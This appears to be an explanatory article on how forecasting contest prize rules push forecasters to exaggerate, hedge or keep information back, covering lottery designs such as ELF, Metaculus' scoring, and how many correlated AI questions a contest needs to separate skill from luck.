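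A forecaster in the top 1% on Foretell, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster commented that a Yes would earn a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years to resolve, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Sempere and Lawsen take this as an admission that the reported probability was not the forecaster's true one. The motive was impatience as much as rank, but forecasters have reason to think the same way about long-range AI questions.

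Evidence from the Good Judgment Project suggests that exaggeration was uncommon among its forecasters, even though they had a reason to chase rank because the top 2%, called superforecasters, got a paid trip to a conference. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied thousands of these forecasters over three years and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. If exaggeration had been common, they should have looked overconfident. However, most of them were nowhere near the top 2%, so the result doesn't rule out exaggeration among the contenders.

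Crowd forecasts on the software behind Good Judgment Open also show no sign of widespread exaggeration. Posting as BenRoesch on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Cultivate Labs developer who defended the site's accuracy score wrote that he regularly worried about prizes creating perverse incentives and thought it important to avoid top-heavy rewards. But he reported that the crowd's combined forecast improved when the company pushed it closer to 0 or 100%, so the crowd had been too cautious.

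The average of honest forecasts can also be too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start from 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Together, the three pieces justify about 93%, but the average forecast is still 70%. If each person exaggerated to 85%, the average would be closer to 93%.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is a weak argument for rank prizes because, as they note, better ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports. An organiser who wants a more extreme crowd forecast can collect honest probabilities and then push the combined forecast toward 0 or 1. If forecasters exaggerate their reports instead, it is hard to know how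 much of the exaggeration to undo.

Cautious forecasts can also score well in a contest scored against the crowd. Entropic Thoughts' *Quarterly Cup 2023 Q4 Retrospective* describes a second-place finish among 825 people in a Metaculus tournament. When the crowd gave Liberia's president a 60% chance of re-election, the forecaster said 50%. The president lost, and that forecast accounted for more than a sixth of the forecaster's total score.

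### Do more questions restore honesty?

Metaculus responded to Sempere and Lawsen by proposing more questions per contest. It suggested that with more than about 20, the chance of winning through extreme forecasts would become vanishingly small. Metaculus still describes its tournament scoring as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, but AI questions often don't meet this condition because many depend on the same few events.

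The simulations support this only in part. In the five-question contest, the reward for distorting one forecast became much smaller once there were about ten questions. But Sempere and Lawsen also simulated 100 players answering 30 numeric questions, with prizes for the top five. The perfect predictor won a prize about 10% of the time, while players in some of the less accurate groups did so about 15% of the time. Those players scored worse on average, but their scores varied more, and there were enough of them for some to get lucky.

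Monroe and colleagues draw each forecaster's total score as a bell curve centered on the expected score, with a width that shows how far luck might move it. A weaker forecaster can win only where their curve overlaps the leader's. Extremizing lowers the weaker forecaster's expected score a little but widens their curve, so more of it reaches the leader's scores. The leader can hedge by reporting probabilities between their own beliefs and the other contestants' forecasts. Hedging also lowers the expected score, but it narrows the leader's curve and protects the lead.

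These invented figures show the sizes involved. The gap is the stronger forecaster's total minus the weaker one's.

| | Expected gap | Typical effect of luck on the gap (standard deviation) | Weaker forecaster's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 10 | 10 | 16% |
| Weaker one extremizes | 12 | 15 | 21% |
| Stronger one hedges | 9 | 7 | 10% |
| Both honest, four times as many questions | 40 | 20 | 2% |

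The last row is why many people expect forecasters to report honestly again in long contests. When the number of questions quadruples, the expected gap quadruples but the effect of luck only doubles, so the curves move apart and forecasters have less to gain from gambling.

Monroe and colleagues proved that the incentive to report honestly doesn't always return. In their example, one forecaster knows the exact chance of every event, while the others know nothing and would honestly say 50% each time. Suppose Petra knows which answer to each question has a 70% chance of being right, while Quinn always says 50%. Quinn's average Brier score is exactly 0.25. Petra scores 0.09 when the likelier answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so she beats Quinn if the likelier answer is wrong on fewer than 40% of questions. If she hedges to 60%, she scores 0.16 or 0.36 and wins if it is wrong on fewer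 than 45%. The table counts a tie as half a win.

| Questions | Petra's chance of winning if she says 70% | If she says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 92% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Hedging worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01 per question, but it raises her chance of winning in both contests. Monroe and colleagues found that, for a leader who believes 90%, reporting 70% on every question beats any nearly honest set of reports if the rivals are also nearly honest and there are at least 32 questions, with no upper limit.

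The proof settles the theoretical claim, but the practical incentive to hedge is weak. In that 32-question contest, an honest leader would have a better than 99.9% chance of beating a field of people saying 50%. Hedging would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance, so few people would bother. Anyone relying on the forecasts would lose far more if the leader did hedge, because they would read 70% where the best-informed person believed 90%.

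Monroe and colleagues also found that rank prizes leave forecasts nearly honest when there are two contestants, each unsure how the other will score and each putting their own chance of winning at roughly 20% to 80%. Suppose luck moves the gap between them by about 10 points, as in the first row of the earlier table, and one of them can take a fair gamble that adds or subtracts 10 points. If the two are level, the gamble leaves the chance of winning at 50%. It raises the chance from 2% to 8% for a contestant who is 20 points behind, and lowers it from 98% to 92% for one who is 20 points ahead. Extremizing is a gamble that also lowers the expected score, so a contestant who is level does best by reporting honestly, which maximizes that score.

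Adding questions lowers the limit on how far the two forecasters' reports will stray from their beliefs, but slowly, since halving the limit takes about 16 times as many questions. It also widens the score gap between forecasters of unequal skill, so that one ends up clearly ahead and the conditions for honest reporting no longer hold.

Most leaderboards have far more than two contestants. If ten equally good forecasters compete for one prize, each has to beat the best of the other nine, so each is in the same position as a forecaster who is behind. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect good forecasters to exaggerate when they are closely matched. They also conjecture that the best forecaster would still usually win a long contest. If so, the ranking could be right even though the reported probabilities were distorted.

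Metaculus has made its prizes less top-heavy, which should help more than the question count alone. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain calculated from past tournaments that the best forecaster received an average of 41% of the prize money under the old rule and would have received 21% under its 2024 replacement, which pays in proportion to the square of the total Peer score.

Making prizes proportional to squared scores still rewards some gambling by people with low totals. Suppose Ravi and everyone else believe that the last question has an 80% chance of Yes. If he has 50 points and says 80%, he stays at 50, and his prize is proportional to 50² = 2,500. If he says 90%, a Yes takes him to 61.8 points, and a No takes him below zero, where he wins nothing. His expected prize is then proportional to 0.8 × 61.8², or about 3,050, which is 22% higher. If he had 600 points, the same exaggeration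 would lower his expected prize by about 1%. Strong forecasters build up totals like that in a long tournament, so they have little reason to gamble.

### Keeping information from rivals

Rank prizes also give forecasters a reason to hide what they know, which is one explanation for the low comment rates among Metaculus' leaders. Jake Gloudemans, who had won both Metaculus Quarterly Cups he entered, describes doing this in a passage that Entropic Thoughts quotes. A few times he found obscure information showing that the true chance of an event was below 1%, while the crowd was at 20 or 30%. He could have moved the whole crowd with one comment, but that would have lost him the points he stood to gain by being more accurate than everyone else, so he said nothing.

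Under the Relative score that the tournament used, someone who says 1% while the crowd stays at 25% earns ln(0.99/0.75) = 0.28 if the answer is No. The blogger at Entropic Thoughts averaged 0.029 per question, third best among people who answered at least 35% of the questions. Keeping one discovery secret until the question closed was therefore worth nearly ten questions of forecasting at that level. If Gloudemans had shared his discovery and the crowd had moved to 1%, he would have earned nothing for it.

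The same author relied mainly on the Metaculus comment section for information but wrote few comments during the tournament. Forecasters like this can finish near the top by using what other people share. Sempere and Lawsen expect this to get worse over time, because forecasters who share will fall in the rankings relative to those who don't. Generous forecasters may anticipate this and stop sharing, or share only among themselves.

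Forecasters who don't explain their reasoning hide less on a site that shows each person's forecasts. BenRoesch called this visibility a saving grace of his company's software, because a forecaster who writes a misleading comment can't hide a probability that contradicts it. If someone with a good record forecasts 100% and leaves the comment blank, rivals can also infer that the person probably knows something. They can copy the number, but they can't check the reasoning or use it on related questions.

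Deliberate deception is a bigger problem where money is at stake. In July 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, a political betting market, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the main motive was to troll the press, with profit second. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider false information an urgent problem on forecasting sites, but thought that might be only because the contests were still small.

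Some organisers now pay forecasters for sharing information as well as for accuracy. In a 21-question contest on policy, RAND and Metaculus gave separate prizes for accuracy and for comments that identified what would drive the outcomes. The accuracy prizes were fairly flat, at $927 for first place, $785 for second and $774 for third, so a forecaster who slipped from second to third after sharing a useful fact would have lost $11.

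## Can a contest make honest reporting the best strategy?

Flatter prizes weaken the incentive to exaggerate but don't remove it. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule for choosing a single winner can ensure that an honest report always gives a strictly better chance of winning than any other. A rule is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

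The proof works by counting. Suppose a contest has one yes/no question and the rivals' forecasts are already in. Any probability Nina reports has one of four results: she always wins, she never wins, she wins only if the answer is Yes, or she wins only if it is No. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must win in the same cases. If her only rival, Omar, has said 90%, Nina's reports of 80%, 50% and 10% all win only if the answer is No. If she believes 80%, she gains nothing by saying 80% instead of 10%. With two questions there are 16 patterns of winning and losing, and with ten the number of patterns has 309 digits, but it is still finite.

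The theorem rules out only deterministic contests in which honesty is strictly better than any other report, whatever the rivals report. A deterministic contest can still remove any reason to lie, for example by giving the prize to whoever registered first, but then forecasters have no reason to be honest either. A deterministic rule can't avoid such ties in every situation. The theorem's condition must also hold even if Nina knows her rivals' forecasts. If she is unsure about them, each change to her report may slightly alter her chance of winning, which leaves some room for deterministic designs.

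### A lottery with honest odds

Witkowski and colleagues' solution is to draw the winner at random and give better forecasters better odds. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. Each forecaster gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

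Here is how it would treat Ann, Bill and Carol, the forecasters from the Peer score example, on the FrontierMath question that resolved No.

| Forecaster | Chance of Yes | Score (1 − Brier) | Average of the other two | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 0.998 | 0.855 | 38.1% |
| Bill | 20% | 0.960 | 0.874 | 36.2% |
| Carol | 50% | 0.750 | 0.979 | 25.7% |

The chances add up to 100% for the same reason that Peer scores add up to zero. No chance can be negative, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Ann can't affect the average she is compared with, so her chance of winning is a third of her own score plus a number she doesn't control. The score is proper, so she maximises her chance by reporting what she believes. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

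Simply dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also give chances of winning that add up to 100%, but honest reporting would no longer be guaranteed to be the best strategy. In Witkowski and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and faces one rival, who has said 100%. If the answer is No, the rival scores zero, so the forecaster is certain to win with any report below 100%. Within that range, her report affects her chances only if the answer is Yes, so she does better by reporting more than 50%.

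| Her report | Chance if Yes | Chance if No | Average, dividing by the sum | Average under ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 43% | 100% | 71% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 49% | 100% | 74% | 58% |

Dividing a forecaster's score by the sum of the scores makes her score count for more in some outcomes than in others, because that sum depends on the outcome. Subtracting the rival's score instead shifts her chance of winning without changing how much her own score counts.

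### What the lottery costs

Suppose Nina says 80%, Omar says 90%, and the true chance is 80%. With two forecasters, a single ELF draw gives Nina a 48.5% chance of winning if the answer is Yes and 58.5% if it is No. On average she wins 0.8 × 48.5 + 0.2 × 58.5 = 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An ordinary contest with one question would be worse, since Nina would beat Omar only 20% of the time if both reported honestly.

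Witkowski and colleagues proved that with two forecasters and one question, no contest where honest reporting is the best strategy can pick the better forecaster more often than ELF does. The proof covers rules that treat entrants alike, never favour the less accurate one, and have chances of winning that change smoothly with the reports.

With several questions, ELF averages each person's chance of winning across them, then holds one draw to pick the winner. Honest reporting remains the best strategy however closely the questions are linked, but adding questions doesn't make the best forecaster more likely to win. Nina would still win only 50.5% of the time after 100 questions like this one. In a field of 100 people, even a perfect forecaster could never have more than a 2% chance of winning.

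The repeated version, I-ELF, holds a separate draw for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The table compares it with an ordinary contest in which Nina and Omar both report honestly and the highest total wins. The comparison treats the questions as independent and counts a tie as half a win.

| Questions | Nina wins on highest total | Nina wins under I-ELF |
|---|---|---|
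| 1 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 62% | 51% |
| 100 | just under 90% | 54% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 16,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Nina scores 0.03 less than Omar on each question that resolves Yes and 0.17 more on each that resolves No. If the highest total score wins, she beats him over 100 questions when more than 15 resolve No, and she can expect 20 to. Under I-ELF, the random draws add so much luck that she needs about 16,000 questions to have the same chance of beating him.

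Witkowski and colleagues proved that I-ELF picks the most accurate forecaster with a probability that approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Its honesty guarantee also requires forecasters to believe the questions are independent. Suppose a contest has three questions, each on whether a different benchmark will be beaten by December, and all three will resolve Yes if one lab releases its new model and No if it doesn't. Nina thinks the chance of a release is 50%, and Omar reports 100% on all three questions. If Nina reports 50% on the first two, her third report matters only if she and Omar each win one of the first two draws. If the model comes out, Omar's perfect scores keep her chance in each draw at 37.5%, and they win one each 47% of the time. If it doesn't, her chance in each draw is 87.5%, and they win one each only 22% of the time. Her third report is therefore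 about twice as likely to matter when the answer is Yes, so her best third report is 0.47/(0.47 + 0.22), or 68%, rather than her honest 50%.

### Why the log score doesn't fit

ELF needs a score with a lowest possible value, because a forecaster's chance of winning can't be negative. The log score, on which Metaculus bases its Peer and Baseline scores, has no lowest value. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest of this kind can both make honest reporting the best strategy and always favour the more accurate forecaster if it measures accuracy by an unbounded score such as the log score.

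Metaculus could get around this because it limits yes/no forecasts, which keeps its log scores within a span of about 6.9 units. Dividing the scores by 6.9 would make them fit ELF. But the scale has to cover the worst possible error, so ordinary differences in skill become tiny. Nina's expected lead of 0.044 on the log score would shrink to 0.006, and her chance of winning a single draw would fall from 50.5% to 50.3%.

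Switching to the Brier score would avoid that problem but could change who counts as the better forecaster. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 10% chance, and one person says 1% while another says 25%. Under the Brier score, the person who said 1% does better, with an expected extra penalty of 0.008 compared with forecasting 10%, against 0.023 for the other. The log score penalises near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong, so the person who said 25% does better, with an expected extra penalty of 0.07 against 0.14. This difference is significant for a site with many questions about unlikely breakthroughs.

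### Finding the best forecaster with fewer questions

I-ELF gets worse at picking the best forecaster as more people enter. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) considers one perfect forecaster competing against people who are always certain of the wrong answer. With 99 such rivals, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning the draw on each question, and each rival has about a 1% chance. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster can expect two wins, while about eight rivals will have three or more by luck. An ordinary leaderboard would identify the perfect forecaster after one question.

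They proved that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of entrants (more exactly, as n log n). Their alternative holds one draw at the end, using a method from machine learning called multiplicative weights:

chance of winning = e^(η × own total score) / sum of e^(η × total score) over all forecasters

The number η sets how strongly the draw favours high totals. Like the lottery that encouraged dishonest reports, this one divides by a sum, but if η is small, no single question changes the sum much. Frongillo and colleagues proved that a forecaster who wants to win will never report a probability more than 4η away from their belief. An η of 0.0025 keeps reports within one percentage point of belief.

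The table shows how many questions are enough, by their formulas, to guarantee at least a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy here means the average squared distance from the true probabilities.

| Forecasters | Highest total, if everyone is honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
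| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest could need far fewer questions. But the Metaculus bot contest mentioned earlier had only 327, and a gap of 0.1 is very large. Superforecasters led the best AI model on ForecastBench by 0.02 in October 2025, and guaranteeing a winner within 0.02 of the best would take 25 times as many questions as guaranteeing one within 0.1.

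The new lottery needs fewer questions than I-ELF only when the field is large. With just Nina and Omar, and an η of 0.01, it would need about 22,000 questions to pick Nina 90% of the time, more than I-ELF. Its other advantage is that it can handle some correlation between questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) showed that if each question depends strongly on only a few others, the guarantee still holds but requires more questions. The number rises with the square of the size of these groups of related questions, so groups of five need about 25 times as many.

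### Scoring forecasters against the best of the others

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) return to a deterministic contest but change what forecasts are compared with. They argue that the problem is scoring people against a Yes or No outcome that is partly luck. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who sensibly forecast 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88.

To score a forecaster on one question, the WOMAC method finds the few percent of other forecasters who were most accurate on the remaining questions. It averages their forecasts on the question being scored, and the forecaster's score is the squared distance from that average. If the average is 4%, a forecaster who said 6% scores 0.0004, even if the event happened.

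They tested this on 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest. They drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone with both methods, and checked which score better predicted people's Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC did better on average over 150 random draws for each number of questions, as it did on data from an IARPA tournament. This is good evidence that WOMAC finds skilled forecasters with fewer questions.

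The evidence on honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if a contest scores forecasters against the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because forecasters don't know what their rivals will report. But no organiser knows the true probabilities, and the proof doesn't cover WOMAC's estimates of them. Old forecasts can't show whether WOMAC encourages honesty, because nobody made them expecting to be scored by it.

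Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to start guessing what others will say, because WOMAC chooses the comparison group by its accuracy on real outcomes. But someone who knows something the whole group has missed, as Jake Gloudemans sometimes did, would still score better by matching the group. If the best of the other forecasters were at 25%, his WOMAC penalty would be 0.058 for saying 1% and zero for saying 25%. Likewise, the few people who foresee an AI breakthrough would lose points for forecasting it.

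Another option is to drop the single winner. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) has AI models stake different amounts on their forecasts and pays each one according to the result. Honest prediction is the best strategy for each model, whatever the others do and however much it stakes. This could work well for combining the forecasts of many models, but it doesn't identify a winner.

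### Metaculus' squared scores

Metaculus also pays many people instead of one, in proportion to the square of their total Peer score. Paying in proportion to the total itself would have been closer to a proper scoring rule, but Sylvain found that on past tournaments it gave every forecaster only a tiny share. Squaring gives more of the money to the best forecasters. Sylvain's example in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* has 30 questions and a $1,000 pool. A forecaster who averages +40 has a total of 1,200 and wins $762, an equally good one who joined halfway through wins $190, and one who averages +10 wins $48. Two people with negative totals win nothing.

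One way to test Metaculus' description of its scoring as "essentially proper" is to expand the expected square:

expected square of the total = (expected total)² + variance of the total

Under a proper score, honest reports give the highest expected total. Exaggeration lowers it but usually increases the variance, and the square rewards both.

Take Ravi's question again, which he and everyone else thought had an 80% chance of Yes. An honest report earns a Peer score of 0 either way. Reporting 90% earns +11.8 if the answer is Yes and −69.3 if it is No, which averages −4.4 with a variance of about 1,052. If Ravi expects M points from the other questions, the exaggeration changes the expected square by

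1,052 + 4.4² − 2 × 4.4 × M, or about 1,072 − 8.9M

This is positive only if M is below about 121. For very small exaggerations, the break-even point is 100 points regardless of the probability. The forecaster who averaged +10 over 30 questions has 300 points, well above both thresholds, and would lose by gambling, while someone who averaged +2 would gain.

The break-even point is higher when the forecaster already disagrees with the other forecasters. Suppose one question is left, the forecaster thinks the probability is 80%, and everyone else reports 60%.

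| Points so far | Expected square if honest | Best report | Expected square with best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45,300 | 99.9% | 50,400 |
| 600 | 372,600 | 83% | 372,900 |
| 1,200 | 1,463,600 | 81% | 1,463,700 |

A forecaster with 200 points can raise their expected prize by 11% by claiming near-certainty. At 600 points, the report that maximizes the expected prize is only three percentage points from the honest one, and it raises the prize by less than 0.1%. So "essentially proper" is a fair description for the people who win most of the money, but not for those near zero. More questions help skilled forecasters move away from zero, but Peer scores always sum to zero, so many entrants will stay near or below it. Their exaggerations do less damage than they could, because a few extreme forecasts hardly move the community prediction.

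The incentive reverses for a forecaster who is far ahead. Metaculus divides the square of each person's total by the sum of everyone's squares, so a forecaster with total x, whose rivals' squares add up to c, gets a share of x²/(x² + c). Once that share passes a quarter of the pool, each extra point in x adds less to it than the last. Bad luck would then lower the leader's share more than equally good luck would raise it, so the leader has a reason to hedge by moving their forecasts towards everyone else's. Sylvain calculated an average share of 21% for the best forecaster, so this would affect only unusually dominant winners, such as the one with $762 in the example.

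The rule it replaced had a bigger flaw. From 2021 until 2024, Metaculus made prizes proportional to coverage times e raised to the power of the total Relative score. A forecaster who says 80% when everyone else says 60% therefore multiplies their prize by 0.8/0.6 if the answer is Yes and by 0.2/0.4 if it is No. If they believe 80%, the expected multiplier is 1.17, but saying 99.9% raises it to 1.33. This holds however many points they already have, as long as their share of the pool is small. Metaculus had based the formula on the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. Honest reporting is best for forecasters with that goal, but not for those who want the most prize money on average.

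### Lottery prizes in practice

Platforms have tried lotteries, though rarely. Sempere (2020), in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, recommended that contests with few questions award prizes randomly, with better odds for better forecasters. BenRoesch, the Cultivate Labs developer, replied that his company had used probabilistic rewards and that they seemed "somewhat helpful". He didn't say how the company had set the odds or what it had compared the results with, so this is the impression of someone with relevant experience, not a test result.

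Some lotteries still give forecasters a reason to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues mention a contest that drew its winners at random, with equal chances, from everyone who finished above a cut-off on the leaderboard, so a forecaster just below the cut-off could still gain by gambling. In a play-money prediction market, an organiser could instead give each trader a chance of winning proportional to their account balance. Traders would then do best by maximising their expected balance, provided that no money leaves the system.

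In 2020, Metaculus thought a lottery was a good fix for a contest with too few questions, but it was unsure about using lotteries more widely. It also saw a legal problem with the alternative of paying people strictly according to how well they predict, since that is effectively betting. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no meaningful competition had used ELF or the multiplicative weights lottery. They think one important reason is that organisers want the same forecasts always to produce the same winner.

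Witkowski and colleagues point out that an organiser could run either ELF or I-ELF in a spreadsheet, and that forecasters could keep updating their forecasts if the organiser held the draws after everyone had finished. The difficulty is that an organiser would have to explain to the most accurate forecaster why someone else won. Many organisers also want a simple prize list. When Metaculus ran Astral Codex Ten's 2024 contest, it paid fixed prizes from $1,000 for first place to $200 for fifth, and noted that these differed from its usual prizes, which align with proper scoring rules.

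A lottery for the money also leaves the public ranking in place, and people may care more about their rank than about a few hundred dollars. Witkowski and colleagues suggest ranking forecasters by the number of I-ELF draws they win, which keeps reports honest as long as everyone prefers a higher rank. But after 100 questions, that ranking would put Omar above Nina 46% of the time.

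## How many AI questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

An ordinary leaderboard contains plenty of luck, because chance partly decides how questions resolve. Suppose Sara and Tom answer the same questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. Sara always forecasts 20%, the correct probability, and Tom always forecasts 30%. When a question resolves No, Sara's Brier score is 0.05 better than Tom's (0.04 against 0.09). When it resolves Yes, hers is 0.15 worse (0.64 against 0.49). On average, she leads by 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question.

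Tom comes out ahead whenever more than a quarter of the questions resolve Yes. If the questions are independent, this happens 19% of the time in a 50-question contest and 2.5% of the time in a 246-question contest.

### The sample-size formula

The figure of 246 comes from a formula for comparing two forecasters on the same independent questions. The gap between Sara and Tom on a single question has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.08, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. Averaging over n questions shrinks the SD to 0.08/√n. By convention, a lead is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times this smaller figure, because two equally good forecasters would be that far apart only 5% of the time. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 × SD/√n and solving for n gives

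n ≈ (1.96 × SD / gap)²

For Sara and Tom, this is (1.96 × 0.08 / 0.01)², or about 246 questions. Even with that many, Sara's measured lead will be significant only about half the time, because luck makes it smaller than 0.01 as often as larger. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed (SD 0.08) | Questions for an 80% chance of a significant result |
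|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62 | about 125 |
| 0.01 | 246 | about 500 |
| 0.005 | 983 | about 2,000 |

An SD of 0.08 is realistic. Dominus estimated the superforecasters' lead over market prices on ForecastBench from 57 questions, and the margin of error on that estimate implies an SD of about 0.065. Cassi AI's system beat market prices by 0.0047 more than the superforecasters did. At an SD of 0.08, confirming that gap would take more than 1,100 shared questions. The system and the superforecasters have no questions in common.

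FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, compared nine AI agents on the same 1,430 yes/no questions. The comparison found significant differences in 22 of the 36 possible pairs but left the other 14 unsettled, even though it used more questions than most contests ask in a year. One agent was clearly ahead, but the next four were close together.

### Why 50 AI questions can count as five

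The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't, because benchmark scores, release dates and company revenue can all depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose one year in four is a fast year, in which half of the questions resolve Yes, and in other years only 10% do. Each question still has a 20% chance of Yes when the year begins, so Sara's forecasts are still exactly right. Vic, who knows nothing about AI, joins the contest and forecasts 50% on every question.

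| | Average Brier score in a fast year | In a slow year | Across all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara (20%) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Tom (30%) | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Vic (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, so a fast year reverses the ranking. Vic wins because his ignorance happened to produce the highest forecasts. Tom now beats Sara about 25% of the time whether the contest has 50 questions or 5,000, because the gaps between their scores depend almost entirely on one thing, the pace of progress that year.

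Statisticians describe this with the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information. If the score gaps on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, the variance of the average gap is (1 + (n − 1)r) times what it would be with independent questions. Dividing n by that factor gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, close to the example's 0.19, 50 questions count as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent questions. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Sara needs 246 independent questions to confirm her lead over Tom, so if r is above about 0.004, no number of questions from the same year would be enough.

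The relevant correlation is between the gaps in two forecasters' scores on different questions, so it depends on who is being compared. Sara and Tom disagree in the same direction on every question, so their gaps rise and fall together. If Tom's forecasts were higher than Sara's on half of the questions and lower on the other half, a fast year would help him on some and hurt him on others, and the gaps would be nearly independent. A leaderboard can therefore be good at separating two people who agree about the pace of progress but bad at separating someone who expects fast progress from someone who expects slow progress.

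*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that an honest forecaster may almost never win a contest whose questions share a hidden cause. In its example, a hidden coin toss decides whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of Yes, so the honest forecast is 50%. One rival always says 67% and the other always says 33%. Whichever way the coin lands, one rival has the right probability and an expected log score of −0.64 per question, against −0.69 for the honest forecaster. The honest forecaster finishes first about 13% of the time with 50 questions and almost never with 500, so adding questions makes the problem worse.

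The same would apply to AI systems. Someone forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024 could have assumed one result in the US presidential election and answered every political question accordingly. When a benchmark ranks many models with different biases, the top one has probably guessed right on something like this, so its score overstates its skill. *Pitfalls* recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods with different forecasting dates, so that any one big event affects only one period. For questions about the pace of AI, this means waiting several years.

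### When questions are copies of one another

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest, however many questions it has, can reliably find the best forecaster under every possible pattern of correlation among its questions. In the extreme case, the questions are all copies of one another, so they all resolve the same way.

In a contest made up of 1,000 copies of one question, Nina forecasts 80% and Omar forecasts 90%. Nina is the better forecaster if the true chance is 80%, and Omar is if it is 90%. All the copies resolve the same way, so the organiser learns no more from 1,000 answers than from one. A rule that picks Omar 95% of the time when the true chance is 90% must almost always pick him after a Yes. But Yes is also the usual result when the true chance is 80%, so the same rule can pick Nina at most 10% of the time when she is the better forecaster.

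Real AI questions are usually more correlated within a topic than between topics. If 50 questions fall into ten unrelated topics of five, with r = 0.2 within each topic, the effective number is about 28 instead of 4.6. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found signs of such clustering in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. The forecasts showed no bias when it pooled all the questions, but did show some when it looked separately at categories such as economic indicators and counts of research papers.

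### Four ways to weight questions

An organiser can give correlated questions less weight. Even with equal weighting, the organiser must choose whether to weight questions or daily forecasts equally, because forecasters update their forecasts daily. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), the IARPA tournament averaged each question's daily scores and then averaged across questions. If it had averaged all the daily scores together, a question open for 300 days would have counted ten times as much as one open for 30. In the paper's data, each of four forecasting systems had made 8,968 daily forecasts, but on only 76 questions.

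Suppose a contest has 40 questions on AI benchmarks, five on chip exports and five on AI companies' revenue. The table shows four ways to weight the questions. One is Metaculus's formula, which gives each question in a group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Metaculus designed it for groups of logically related questions, but the table applies it to whole topics.

| Weighting | Each benchmark question | Each of the other ten | Benchmarks' share of the total weight |
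|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Metaculus' group formula | 0.13 | 0.43 | 55% |
| By effective number (r = 0.2) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 45% |
| Equal weight for each topic | 0.025 | 0.2 | 33% |

Weighting every question equally is the easiest method to explain, but the benchmark questions, and therefore the pace of progress, then determine the ranking. Giving each topic the same weight puts two thirds of the score on ten questions, which leaves a lot to luck. ForecastBench similarly gives market and dataset questions half of the score each. Weighting by effective number gives the least noisy comparison if r is right and the better forecaster is equally far ahead in every topic, but the organiser has to guess r or estimate it from earlier contests.

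Another option is to weight questions by how well they separate good forecasters from bad, as item response models do. This could backfire with AI questions. In a fast year, forecasters who expected rapid progress would beat those who expected slow progress on one benchmark question after another. A model that doesn't account for the shared cause would treat this consistency as evidence of skill and give more weight to questions about the pace of progress, when they should get less.

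### Metaculus' weights in practice

Metaculus proposed unequal weights for its third-quarter 2024 contest for AI bots, which had more than 300 yes/no questions and a $30,000 prize pool. The questions ranged beyond AI, covering topics from elections to geomagnetic storms.

| Type of question | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| New and unrelated to others | 1 | 1 |
| Asked for the second time | 0.5 | – |
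| Asked for the third time | 0.33 | – |
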